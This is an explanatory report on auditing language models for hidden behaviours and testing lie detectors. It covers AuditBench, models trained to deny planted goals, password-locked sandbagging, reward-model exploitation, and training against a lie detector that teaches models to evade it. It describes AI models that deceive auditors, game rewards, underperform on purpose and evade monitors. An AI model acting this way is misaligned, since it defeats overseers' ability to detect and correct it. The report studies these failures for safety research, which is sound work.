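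According to Sheshadri and colleagues, the agent limited to chat had about the same access that most companies sell to outsiders. An independent auditor's result without the developer's cooperation might therefore be closer to 35.5% than 58.0%.

### Documents, demonstrations and training against confession

Half of the 56 models learned their behavior from 3,000 demonstrations, conversations in which an assistant showed the behavior, mixed with 3,000 ordinary conversations. The other half learned the same 14 behaviors from documents. Each of these models was trained on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which testers had observed the behavior in an AI called PRISM-4. The model then showed the behavior when its instructions said that it was PRISM-4.

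The models that had learned their behavior from documents were much easier to audit. Text completion with a helper found the behavior in 86.6% or 82.6% of attempts on these models, depending on how they had been trained not to confess. Its average over all the models was 58.0%, which implies a success rate of only about 31% on those that had learned from demonstrations. The difference is probably because the first group had read descriptions of their own behavior as plain text. When they continue plain text, they tend to produce similar descriptions, which the auditor can read.

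This makes the high scores less impressive, because a developer worried about a hidden goal would not normally have trained the model on thousands of documents describing that goal. A goal that arose in ordinary training would more likely come from rewarded behavior, which is more like training on demonstrations than on documents. Sheshadri and colleagues don't claim to know which type of model is the better guide to future systems.

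After planting the behaviors, the researchers found that many models admitted to them when asked. They used automated attacks to collect these confessions and had another model rewrite them without the admissions. The weaker version of the training used only the rewritten answers, while the stronger version also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. According to Anthropic's summary, models that had learned the behaviors from documents confessed on more than 50% of test prompts before this training and less than 2% after the stronger version.

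Training against confession also made the agent's work harder, though less drastically. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on models trained on documents with the weaker training against confession, and in 22.2% on models trained on demonstrations with the stronger version. On the second group, no tool raised the agent's success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over chat alone, and nine of the twelve tools lowered it.

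Before this training, an auditor could learn about many of the document-trained models' planted behaviors by asking. Once the models had learned to deny these behaviors, she had to watch what they did. They still showed the behaviors because the researchers included demonstrations in the training to preserve them. The flattering model, for example, could deny that it flattered people but still flattered them. Watching a model would probably help an auditor less if it showed its behavior only in rare situations.

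It isn't clear that the denials are lies. The early confessions suggest the models had some awareness of their behavior, and the later training may have taught them to hide it. But they may instead have learned to answer "no" by reflex to any question about hidden behavior, like the model trained to give Alice wrong answers. A successful audit doesn't show which explanation is right, although other researchers have since run lie detectors on the same models.

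### Why good tools did not always help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence on its own and still not help the agent. They call this the tool-to-agent gap, and their examples show several causes.

The agent without a helper never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. It succeeded only about 15% of the time on behaviors that the version with a helper reliably exposed. When it could choose the opening words of the model's answer, it often chose words the model would probably have used anyway.

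Some tools gave the agent misleading evidence. The worst was honesty steering, which is meant to make a model more honest by shifting its activations along a direction that separates honest from deceptive responses. Steered models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these false confessions. Cooney and colleagues found that the ordinary Llama that AuditBench is built on already falsely claims to have a hidden objective. Steering seems to have made the models more likely to confess, whether or not the confession was true.

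Summaries of test conversations also distracted the agent. They came from Petri, an automated tool that holds many long conversations with a model, mostly to look for serious misconduct such as sabotage. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and half of the agents with summaries used their questions to follow up on possible problems Petri had flagged. The summaries helped the agent find one behavior, deferring to users who are wrong, in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17. But on the model that withholds information to protect animals, they lowered its score from 60 of 64 runs to 37.

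In other cases the agent had the right evidence but didn't know what to make of it. Working out a behavior from a clue is much harder than seeing that the clue fits a known behavior. When the agent investigated the model that cheats on programming problems, a sparse autoencoder showed features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and never checked whether the model was writing the expected answers into its code.

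Tools can make a large difference when the agent follows up the clues they provide. One model is skeptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. In the version that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. It succeeded in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features about AI governance and criticism of governments, in 14 with activation oracles, and in 15 with text completion with a helper.

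Some of this gap may close as agents improve, as Sheshadri and colleagues expect. The tests used a small model as the auditor, and a more capable one might use its tools better without a helper. It might also recognize more of the behaviors through chat alone, in which case the tools would help less.

### Results since February 2026

The highest published overall success rate for the benchmark's agent appears to be 59%, from *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The agent could use an adapter, a small addition to the network trained to make models describe what they have learned. The paper reports 53% for the next-best tool, but AuditBench's own results now show 58.0% for text completion with a helper. With 896 attempts, each of these percentages has a standard error of at least 1.6 points, so the adapter and text completion with a helper are effectively tied.

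*LoRAcles* (2026) also reports the best results on the benchmark, so the record may be somewhat higher than 59%. It describes language models that read the changes training made to another model's weights and answer questions about those changes.

Other methods compare the trained model with the original. Researchers hope that the main change in the weights comes from planting the behavior, and smaller changes from training the model not to confess. If so, they could keep only the main change and ask the model what it does. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, an online post about this method, calls the idea speculative. In *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026), the method clearly beat earlier ones on models that had learned from documents, but did little better than the baseline on models that had learned from demonstrations.

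Some newer results aren't comparable with the earlier ones. *WaXup* (Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé, 2026) raised by 4.7 points the rate at which AuditBench models built on the smaller Qwen3-14B correctly described their own behavior. That rate measures how accurately a model describes itself, not how often an investigator finds the behavior. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an auditor given 50 of a model's answers exactly identified the planted behavior 62% of the time, but it was tested on only 14 models with the weaker training.

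### What a successful audit establishes

An audit succeeds on AuditBench if at least one of the agent's ten guesses is right, and wrong guesses aren't penalized. The agent also starts from the premise that the model has a planted behavior, and it would have to produce ten guesses even for a model without one. A developer who received such a list about her own model would have to check every guess without an answer key.

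*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* gives an example of a false alarm. Its auditor read answers from an ordinary Llama as well as from the AuditBench models. When the prompt forbade the models to deny having goals, the auditor rarely concluded that the ordinary Llama had none, so questions that elicit confessions from models with hidden objectives can also elicit false confessions from models without them.

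An audit that finds nothing is evidence in the model's favor, but often weak evidence. Suppose the programmer thinks there is a 10% chance that her coding assistant has a hidden behavior like those in AuditBench. She runs an audit that would find such a behavior 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm, and it finds nothing. The chance that the assistant has one falls to

(0.1 × 0.42) / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9) ≈ 4.5%.

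If the audit succeeds 31% of the time, as text completion did on models that had learned from demonstrations, the chance falls only to about 7%. Both figures apply only to behaviors similar to those in the benchmark, since nobody knows how often the same audit would find a different kind of goal.

A successful audit doesn't rule out other goals either. Even if the programmer discovers that the assistant writes expected answers into its code, it might also be trying to make her depend on it. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't remove the oddities that Llama already had, so an agent may report a real problem and be marked wrong because nobody planted it.

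Planted behaviors may also be unusually easy to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that training on a narrow subject left strong traces in a model's activations, which fairly simple tools could read. A goal that developed over months of varied training might not leave such a concentrated trace. But researchers can also deliberately make a planted goal harder to find than it would otherwise be, so success rates on planted goals could overstate or understate how well audits would find goals that weren't planted.

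Auditors can test a particular suspicion even if they don't know what triggers the behavior. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, give a model blatant examples of the suspected behavior and train only a small part of its weights on them. A model that already has the behavior should pick it up more readily. They measure this by

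R = (score after training a fraction of the weights) / (score after training all of them).

One audit tested five models trained to misbehave only when their instructions said that nobody would review their answers. Ten kinds of prompting attack failed to distinguish these models from well-behaved controls, but training 5% of the weights worked because each misbehaving model learned its own bad behavior faster than its control did.

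Kane and colleagues also tested behaviors that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't run, though an ordinary set of test prompts showed no sign of this. Its R for that behavior was 0.64 when the researchers trained 5% of the adjustable weights. Its R was 0 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which an earlier large search had found in the model. These results are encouraging for people who use coding assistants, but the researchers have not compared their method with others in a realistic audit. The auditor must also already suspect a behavior to write the examples, although the examples don't have to match it exactly. For the AuditBench model that is skeptical of AI regulation, examples that urged companies to deploy AI quickly and ignore internal safety checks were close enough.

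### Values or habits

Some of AuditBench's planted behaviors are clearly habits rather than values. For example, one model gets more cheerful as a conversation goes on. Other behaviors sound more like values. One model "cares strongly about animal welfare", and another secretly wants its users to become attached to it.

The researchers checked that each model showed its behavior in 50 scenarios designed to bring it out, but that doesn't show whether those descriptions are right. A model that has seen 3,000 conversations in which an assistant steers the talk toward an emotional connection may have learned only to write that kind of reply. If it wanted attachment, it should also pursue it in other ways. For example, it might use a reminder tool to bring lonely users back. The models were also playing a character, PRISM-4, so even a consistent preference might belong to the role and disappear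 when the model isn't playing it.

The 2025 model is a better candidate for having a goal, because a single goal would explain dozens of otherwise unrelated odd behaviors. Its developers left five of the 52 preferences out of its behavioral training. If it acted on those too, it would have turned a claim about reward models into new behavior, as a system trying to please reward models would. A copy of the model built on Llama provides a little evidence of this. Using their adapter, Shenoy and colleagues got the copy to admit to 16 of the 52 behaviors, including one it had only read about, but it never said it was trying to score well with reward models.

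The model might instead be following the rule "do what the study lists", without aiming to score well with reward models. The natural language autoencoder showed that the original model connected its chocolate recipes with known flaws in reward models, but the model could make that connection without it being the reason for the recipes. The tool mainly helped the agents connect the oddities they had already found to reward models, and didn't help them find many more.

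Changing the model's beliefs might distinguish these explanations. Suppose researchers trained it on new documents reporting that the Oxford study was mistaken and that reward models dislike chocolate. If the model was trying to please reward models, it should stop putting chocolate in its recipes. If it kept adding chocolate, the winning teams would have correctly identified what its developers had planted, but not a goal that was guiding its behavior.

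## Lie detectors tested on models known to lie

Researchers can score a lie detector only on statements they know to be lies, so they have to establish what the model believed. An audit can succeed without anyone deciding whether the model believed its own denials. Anthropic published a large test of lie detectors in November 2025, and the UK AI Security Institute published another in June 2026. The two groups used different detectors and differed in how much they did to show that their models knew their statements were false.

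### Anthropic's five settings

Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, collected five settings in which versions of Claude make false statements. They count a statement as a lie if the model believes it is false, whether or not the model means to deceive anyone. Two settings, harm pressure and MASK, use Claude Sonnet 3.7 as Anthropic released it. The other three use models that researchers trained to conceal something.

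| Setting | What the model does | Evidence that it knows better |
|---|---|---|
| Harm pressure | Picks the wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when the user implies a harmful purpose | Picks the right answer when the purpose sounds innocent |
| MASK | Says something false while playing a role that gives it a reason to | Answers truthfully in a separate conversation without that pressure |
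| Password lock | Gets math problems wrong unless the prompt contains a password | Solves the same problems when the password is there |
| Secret side constraint | Follows an instruction written in a simple cipher, then denies knowing about it | Also follows new instructions in the same cipher |
| Hidden objective | Denies having the goal of pleasing reward models (this is the model from the 2025 auditing game) | Some prompting tricks make it write text that suggests it knows |

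In one harm-pressure question, a user who wants to steal a neighbor's WiFi password asks which tool captures network credentials. Claude picks the wrong tool, but it picks the right one when its instructions make it a security expert who helps with defense. Claude would often have refused to answer, so Wang and colleagues started its reply with an open parenthesis, which pushed it to pick one of the lettered answers. They leave open whether people should want a wrong answer here, but think developers should at least be able to detect it.

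The evidence is weakest for the password-locked model. Its developers trained it to imitate a weaker Claude model whenever the password was missing, so it may believe its wrong answers or have no settled belief about them. When Wang and colleagues quoted its solutions back to it, still without the password, it could usually tell the wrong ones from the correct ones (AUROC 0.87). When they had it write the user's next message, the imagined user pointed out a mistake after 77% of the wrong solutions but also after 40% of the correct ones, so such a complaint less than doubles the odds that the solution was wrong.

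People most need a lie detector where they can't check the answers themselves. Wang and colleagues therefore ruled out any method that required knowing the right answers in the five settings. The methods could still use general material, such as lists of true and false facts or examples of honest behavior from other settings.

### How well the methods worked

Further training on examples of confession improved the models' honesty the most. In a typical example, the instructions tell a car-repair assistant to play down dangerous faults, and the assistant admits this when a user asks. The training raised the average share of honest responses across the five settings from 27% to 52%, and prompting the trained models to be honest raised it to 65%. Training on unrelated code or web text had clearly less effect, so the models weren't just forgetting how to lie.

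The improvement was smallest for the hidden objective, the setting most like asking an AI about its values. The extra training made 36% of that model's answers honest, compared with 10% for prompting. Some confessions were detailed, such as one that listed the model's habits of putting chocolate in recipes and adding irrelevant population figures for countries. But an auditor could do about as well by prompting the model for honesty and asking each question four times, if at least one honest answer counts as a success. She would still need a way to recognize the honest answer. Wang and colleagues also don't know how much the model understands about its own goal, so they can't say what score a perfect method would get.

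The simplest lie detection method was hard to beat. The researchers quoted a conversation to the model that had produced it and asked whether it contained falsehoods. Averaged over the five settings, this gave an AUROC of 0.82. The best method, which used the model with honesty training and an honesty prompt as the judge, reached 0.88. Letting a judge read the model's written reasoning helped by 0.04 or less in the three settings where the researchers could try it. Methods that use activations did worse. Steering the model toward honesty before asking it to judge gave an AUROC of 0.54, and linear truth probes did so poorly in early tests that the team stopped working on them.

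Three of these models had learned to lie only in particular circumstances, and nothing in their training taught them to defend the lie when asked about it in a new conversation. Wang and colleagues consider this some evidence that lies which hold up across many contexts don't easily arise by default, though they made little effort to build a model that told such lies. The 0.82 was therefore measured on models that don't cover up their lies when questioned. A model with a reason to protect a lie could also call it true when acting as the judge.

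The detectors would also raise many false alarms. Most of them flagged around 5% of Claude's answers to ordinary user requests. Some of those answers contained errors the model could recognize, so the researchers don't know what the right rate would be. They thought most of the detectors might be useful for picking out conversations for people to review, but weren't confident.

Some lies may need their own detectors. In an earlier model, Claude Haiku 3.5, the team found a sparse-autoencoder feature that responded to correct multiple-choice answers, and a detector built on it made no mistakes in the harm-pressure setting. But choosing such a feature requires knowing what kind of lie to look for. Wang and colleagues found it easier to study how to make models honest than how to detect their lies, partly because they couldn't always be sure that their labels were right.

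### Liars' Bench

*Liars' Bench* (2025), by Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues, is a larger collection of lies and honest answers from open models made by Meta, Google, Mistral and Alibaba. It varies both what the models lie about and why. Some models lie about simple facts because they are instructed to. Others deny knowing the answer to a question from a user who means harm, or claim the opposite of what they normally say about themselves. In one setting, researchers trained models to assume that every user is a man and to deny doing so when asked.

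Cooney and colleagues report that both the Apollo probe and the detector that asks unrelated questions scored close to chance in many of these settings. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, add that the detectors failed mostly on certain types of lie, especially those a reader could not recognize from the conversation alone.

A detector can also score badly because some of the "lies" are not lies. Smith and colleagues examined an early version of the harm-pressure questions, in which the user said that a correct answer would help him make a biological weapon and demanded a single-letter reply. Google's Gemma 3 often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt his plan. Since it told him this, it probably wasn't trying to deceive him. It may have been trying to refuse while still following the instruction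 to reply with a letter. Kretschmar's team has since made the questions less heavy-handed.

### Why examples of lying are hard to confirm

Smith and colleagues borrow a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators just by its shape. An opossum plays dead when threatened, but by instinct. A dog may have learned that whining at the door gets it into the garden, without any idea of what its owner believes. A poker player bluffs because she expects the bluff to change what her opponent thinks. Smith and colleagues want a detector for the poker player's kind of deception, because developers can find and correct simpler habits by ordinary testing.

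One way to find out whether a dog is deceiving its owner out of habit or by plan is to see whether it changes tactics when the owner is plainly skeptical. A programmer could test her coding assistant in a similar way by mentioning that she has seen three red lines in the test log. If it still reports success, its false reports look more like a habit than a plan.

Observers usually know what an animal wants, such as food or safety, so they can infer its beliefs from its actions. With a language model, they are unsure of both its aims and its beliefs. A chatbot also only produces text, so if it contradicts itself, no separate action shows which statement it believed. Smith and colleagues therefore have more hope for models that act as well as talk. If a coding assistant reports that the tests pass and then goes back to fixing the failures, its action is evidence against its report.

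A model's actions inside an invented scenario are open to the same doubts as its statements. In one widely used test, a model plays a trading bot called Alpha, trades on an illegal tip and tells its manager that it had no inside information. The model may have understood the whole exercise as a request to play a dishonest trader. Studying models in real use avoids the invented scenario, but each false statement has more possible explanations, and current models may not deceive strategically in real use at all.

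Another approach is to train a belief into a model and then train the model to lie about it. Researchers still have to check that the model acquired the belief, and they have no better way to do this than for any other belief. Training the model to hide the belief makes this harder.

Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of open models that researchers had trained to conceal something. They concluded that none came with strong enough evidence of what the models believed to test a detector that makes confident claims about belief. For three families, including AuditBench, researchers had checked only that the models behaved as intended. The researchers who trained another family to underperform on tests wrote that their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". The best evidence came from the unreleased model in Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, because it exploited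 flaws in reward models that its training had never rewarded it for exploiting.

### Thirteen liars with readable reasoning

Cooney and colleagues built new models with this problem in mind. They started with two versions of Qwen, an open model from Alibaba with 27 billion parameters, which write out their reasoning before they answer. From each version, they trained seven kinds of liar. Four have behaviors adapted from AuditBench, such as inventing citations about AI safety or giving uncritical praise to anyone who seems to work at Anthropic. Another privately assumes that the user is a woman, and another that the user is a man. The seventh does badly on math questions in English but normally in any other language. One of the 14 models did not lie consistently enough to be useful, which left 13.

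To make each model, the researchers wrote instructions that described the hidden behavior and told the model to deny it. Another AI generated about 2,000 questions, some meant to bring out the behavior and others where it should not appear. Qwen answered the questions following these instructions, and a stronger model tidied the answers. The researchers then trained Qwen on the tidied answers without the instructions.

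The resulting model reasons openly about its secret and then denies it. For example, the model that assumes its users are women, when asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, reasons that the user is female and chooses feminine endings. When asked directly whether it knows the user's gender, it writes in its reasoning that it does and should deny it, then answers that it has no information.

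The researchers kept only answers where the reasoning clearly showed the belief. But the training material included such reasoning, so a model might have learned to write it even if it had little to do with the answer. The researchers therefore gave the gender and math models new questions where the belief mattered but wasn't asked about. The gender model based on the older Qwen acted on its assumption in 60% of cases, and the one based on the newer Qwen did so in 78%. A similar model from *Liars' Bench*, which was supposed to assume that users were men, acted on that assumption 49% of the time. On 94% of new problems, including an interview puzzle that disguised the math in words, the math models reasoned about underperforming.

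This is better evidence than earlier researchers had offered for open models, because the belief shows in the reasoning and also guides behavior in new situations, as a belief should. But only six of the 13 models have both kinds of evidence. For the other seven, whose behaviors come from AuditBench, the only evidence is the reasoning.

The team also made a large set of prompted lies. They took trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, then asked them again under one of 64 prompts that encouraged lying or one of 64 that encouraged honesty. The lying prompts used instruction, pressure or role-play, and half of them also told the model to keep up the lie if challenged. The team tested 31 open models this way, from two billion to a trillion parameters. Some of the role-play prompts may have changed what a model believed, so the researchers use this set mainly to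 compare detectors with each other.

### How four detectors did

Two of the detectors, the Apollo deception probe and the unrelated yes/no questions, came from earlier research. For the third, a new probe called Did-You-Lie, the researchers ask the model whether it lied in its last message and read its activations as it answers yes or no. They trained the probe on conversations about which country a famous city is in. In these, the model either told the truth, lied and then confessed, or lied and then denied lying. They hope a false "no" looks different inside the network from a true one. They set the alarm threshold for all three detectors so that about 1% of answers to ordinary requests would trigger it.

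The fourth detector was a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, which read the model's reasoning and answer but not any instructions to lie. It rated its confidence that the model was lying from 0 to 10, and a rating of 8 or more counted as a lie.

The table gives the median scores of the three detectors that don't read the reasoning, on prompted lies by the two original Qwen models and on the models trained to lie.

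| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained liars | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained liars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

On the models trained to lie, the Apollo probe's balanced accuracy was barely above chance, but its AUROC was 0.75, meaning that a lie scored higher than an honest answer about three times in four. The probe's threshold was in the wrong place for these models. An auditor could reset it if she had labeled lies from the model she was investigating. Auditors normally don't have these, so she wouldn't know where to set it.

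Cooney and colleagues then tested the detectors on models that were instructed, rather than trained, to pretend not to know the user's gender. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions did badly on these models too, so they seem unsuited to this kind of lie whether it comes from training or instruction. The Did-You-Lie probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the instructed models, which suggests that the training caused its drop in accuracy.

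The judge did much better than the other detectors on the trained liars, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But the researchers had kept only answers where the reasoning showed the hidden belief, so every lie in the test came with evidence that a reader could find. Anthropic's judges gained little from reading the reasoning of models that hadn't been trained to reason openly about their lies. The UK result shows that a judge can usually catch a model that writes down its secret, but not how often lying models will do so.

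All four detectors were more accurate on more capable models, though the researchers measured this trend only on prompted lies. The rank correlation between a model's general capability and the detector's accuracy was between 0.41 and 0.71, where 1 would mean that the detector was always more accurate on the more capable model. This is encouraging, since people had feared the opposite. But none of the models had been trained to evade a detector, and a more capable model may also be better at keeping its plans out of its written reasoning.

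### Confirming a lie is already detecting one

Testing a lie detector is circular because labeling a statement as a lie already requires detecting the lie. A test therefore includes only lies that existing methods can catch, but people most want a new detector for the lies those methods miss.

This can lead researchers to choose the wrong detector. Suppose the coding assistant tells 100 lies, and 60 of them leave a trace in its reasoning. Researchers can confirm only those 60, so they test detectors only on those.

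| | Lies caught of the 60 in the test | Lies caught of the other 40 | Test score | Actual share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector that relies on traces in the reasoning | 57 | 2 | 95% | 59% |
| Detector that works equally well on every lie | 42 | 28 | 70% | 70% |

The detector that looks much better in the test catches fewer lies overall. Nobody would notice, because nobody knows about the other 40.

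Smith and colleagues made a related point about labels taken from written reasoning. A detector tested on such labels may respond to a model putting its deception into words rather than to the deception itself. Future models may do more of their thinking without writing it down, or write it in a form that people can't read. A detector that depended on the words would then stop working, and tests built from written reasoning would not have revealed this weakness.

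Cooney and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by using a model's reasoning to confirm what it believes, then running most of their detectors only on its final answer, which doesn't reveal the belief. This doesn't help with the judge. It may not fully help with the probes either, because the model writes its answer after its reasoning, and its activations may still carry information from that reasoning. The researchers say it is unknown whether lies that one method can confirm are also easier for other methods to catch.

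They list other kinds of evidence that could confirm a belief, but consider none sufficient alone. A model may state the belief or act on it in other contexts, and tools that read activations may find it. How the model acquired the belief may also be evidence, since a model that has read a plausible fact in its instructions probably accepts it. Some of these checks can create the belief they are supposed to reveal. For example, if a researcher writes the start of the model's answer and includes part of the secret, the model may continue from there.

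### A weak hope and a strong hope

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two things people might want from lie detectors. The "weak hope" is that a detector will be one useful tool among several in an audit. For that, it could respond to misbehavior in general rather than lying in particular, and a moderate score would be enough. Researchers could test this without proving what any model believed, by checking whether the detector helped auditors catch models that did something harmful.

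The "strong hope" is that detectors will support confident claims about what a model believes, such as that there is less than a 5% chance it believes it has a goal of copying itself out of its developer's control. People could base a safety argument on such a claim, so it needs much better evidence.

The case for settling for the weak hope is that people ultimately want to prevent harmful behavior, whatever the model believes. The case for pursuing the strong one is that the most dangerous models may have to keep their goals in mind across many conversations to carry out a plan unnoticed. Knowing what a model believed could also show whether a harmful act was a mistake. If the coding assistant deletes a failing test once, the programmer can't tell whether it is likely to do so again. She would have good reason to expect it if she knew the assistant was aware of a goal the deletion served.

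Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that the assistant knows it has a hidden goal. She asks it, it says no, and a detector finds the answer honest. If the detector catches 65% of lies and clears 65% of honest answers, the chance falls to

(0.2 × 0.35) / (0.2 × 0.35 + 0.8 × 0.65) ≈ 12%.

On prompted lies by GLM 5.1, a strong open model, the best single-layer detector that didn't read the model's reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.91. Using 91% instead of 65% would lower the chance to about 2%. Cooney and colleagues still judge 0.91 insufficient for the strong hope. The 2% depends on her starting estimate, and would be 9% if she had started at 50%. It also assumes, without support from the results on trained liars, that the detector catches a model hiding a goal as well as it catches one instructed to get trivia questions wrong.

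Cooney and colleagues conclude that the strong hope is far out of reach and the weak one is plausible. To claim more, researchers would have to let opponents train models to beat the detectors, and even then the pressure to evade detection might be weaker than in the training of the most advanced models. A capable model might also recognize a lie-detector test, deliberately lie clumsily during it and lie more skillfully afterward.

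The weak hope hasn't been tested directly either, because the UK team didn't give its detectors to an auditor. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that produced good evidence on their own often failed to help the agent that used them.

### What more access, data and computing power buy

An outside auditor can use a probe only if the developer lets her see the model's activations, which companies resist because they want to protect trade secrets. Goyal and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, measured how much this access helps and whether more data or a larger detector could make up for not having it.

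The test conversations came from *Liars' Bench*, in which four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters answered true-or-false questions after an instruction to be truthful or to deceive. For each model, small neural networks learned to pick out the lies. Some networks saw only the question and reply, while others also saw the model's word probabilities or its activations at one to six depths. The training sets ranged from 100 to 3,000 conversations, and the networks ranged from about 1,200 to 30,000 parameters.

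Access to activations mattered most, but nearly all the benefit came from the layer closest to the output. That layer raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With 100 conversations and this one layer, the networks reached 0.92. With 3,000 conversations and no activations, they reached 0.90, so thirty times as much data did not quite make up for the missing layer. With 3,000 conversations and the layer, they reached 0.98. Making the networks 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

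These figures are for the kinds of lie the networks were trained on. On other kinds of lie from the same benchmark, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most data. On harm-pressure questions where the model picked a wrong answer, the detectors for two of the models did slightly worse than chance. More training data tended to make results on new kinds of lie slightly worse, and more access sometimes did too. This is probably because the networks were learning to recognize the traces left by an instruction to deceive instead of lies in general.

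A developer who wanted to satisfy a regulator could therefore give an auditor one layer of activations and a few thousand labeled lies. The auditor's detector would do very well on similar lies, but neither the activations nor the labels would help much with a lie that arose in some other way. How much access matters, compared with data and computing power, also depends on what the auditor is looking for. Goyal and colleagues found that access mattered less than data and computing power when they estimated how differently a model treats two groups of people. But when they tried to catch a developer who substituted one response for another, a detector that saw only the model's yes/no predictions did no better than chance, however much data it had.

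Access also seems to matter in the search for hidden goals. According to Goyal and colleagues, the teams that found the model's hidden goal in the 2025 auditing game had access to its weights and training data, and the team limited to ordinary queries did not find it.

### Comparing lie detection with audits

The table sets the results on lies beside the results on hidden objectives.

| Test | What the detector or auditor has to produce | Result | Score from guessing |
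|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, five settings | A score for each response | AUROC 0.82 to 0.88 | 0.5 |
| Cooney and colleagues, prompted lies | A verdict on each response | Balanced accuracy 0.81 to 0.85, without reading the reasoning | 0.5 |
| Cooney and colleagues, trained liars | A verdict on each response | Balanced accuracy 0.50 to 0.65, or 0.82 when a judge reads the reasoning | 0.5 |
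| Goyal and colleagues, new kinds of lie | A score for each response | AUROC 0.67 | 0.5 |
| 2025 auditing game, human teams | The hidden goal | Three of four teams | Probably near 0 |
| 2025 auditing game, AI agents | The hidden goal | 13% for one agent, 42% for many combined | Probably near 0 |
| AuditBench, AI agent | The hidden behavior, in ten guesses | 35.5% with chat alone, 58.0% with the best tool | Probably near 0 |

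These numbers don't show which task is easier, because the detector chooses between two answers while the agent has to find one among countless possibilities. A detector with a balanced accuracy of 0.58 is nearly useless, but an agent that identifies an unknown behavior 58% of the time has done something difficult.

An auditor can convert one task into the other. Suppose she has a list of 14 possible hidden behaviors, and the model has one of them. She asks about each, and the model denies them all, so one denial is a lie and 13 are honest. She ranks the denials with the Did-You-Lie probe, whose AUROC on trained liars was 0.75. On average, a quarter of the honest denials will look more suspicious than the lie. That is about three of the 13, so the real behavior will typically rank around fourth, and ten guesses will usually be enough. If her list has 1,000 behaviors, about 250 honest denials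 will rank above the lie, and ten guesses will seldom be enough. The detector therefore helps her much only if she starts with a short list, and the AuditBench agent starts with no list.

To grade an AuditBench run, researchers need to know only which behavior they planted, and they can confirm it by watching the model. Grading a lie detector requires knowing what the model believes, so detectors of hidden behavior are easier to test than detectors of lies. That doesn't make values easier to verify than honesty, because a planted behavior may be only a habit. If researchers had to show that each AuditBench model *wanted* what its behavior suggests, they would face the same circularity as the UK team, because finding out what a model wants is the auditors' job.

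A fair test would compare lie detection with auditing on the same models and the same question. Four of the behaviors in Cooney and colleagues' models come from AuditBench, so researchers could start with AuditBench and add ordinary models with nothing to hide. Each side would judge whether each model has each behavior on a list. The lie-detection side could only question the model and score its denials, while the audit side could watch what the model does but would have to ignore what it says about itself. Both would have the same access, budget and permitted rate of false alarms, and neither would see the reasoning the researchers used to confirm the models' beliefs.

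The list should also include some models that have a hidden behavior without knowing it. Their denials would be sincere, so a perfect lie detector would not flag them, and only the auditors who watched them would have a chance of finding the behavior.

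## Training with lie detectors and rewarded confessions

A lie detector may stop working once developers train a model on its verdicts, because the model can score well either by telling the truth or by telling lies that the detector misses. Developers will still be tempted to train this way, since human raters often prefer a pleasing falsehood when they don't notice it is false, and checking every answer carefully is expensive.

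### Training against a lie detector

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) of FAR.AI tested whether to expect honesty or evasion from training with a lie detector. They used language models to generate about 65,000 examples, each with some facts given to an assistant, a user's question about them, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. An answer counts as deceptive only if it contradicts the facts the model was given, which avoids much of the dispute over what models believe.

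Cundy and Gleave trained a lie detector on the model's activations for 5% of the examples and used it to label the rest. They simulated raters who gave an undetected lie 2 points, a truthful answer 1, and a detected lie −1. Given two answers, the raters chose each with probability proportional to e raised to its score, so they preferred an undetected lie to a truthful answer e² / (e² + e) ≈ 73% of the time, and a detected lie to a truthful answer about 12% of the time.

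The researchers then trained small Llama models on these preferences in two ways. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question and learns from their scores. In DPO, it learns from fixed pairs of answers that it did not write. The table shows three of the resulting models, all based on a Llama model with eight billion parameters.

| Training method | Lies the detector caught during labeling | Deceptive answers after training |
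|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, deception rose abruptly as the detector got worse. When the detector caught 60% to 70% of lies, the trained model deceived users more than 85% of the time, and the detector missed nearly all of its lies. With DPO, deception rose gradually and never exceeded 65%, according to FAR.AI's summary, *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025).

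The model in the second row learned more than the average reward for lying. If the detector catches a lie with probability p, the average reward for lying is 2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p, which exceeds the reward of 1 for telling the truth only if p is below one third. The detector caught 57% of the lies in the data, so a model telling similar lies would have averaged only 0.29. GRPO let the model try many answers and learn which lies got through. DPO gave it only one pair of answers per question, and so much less information about the detector's weaknesses.

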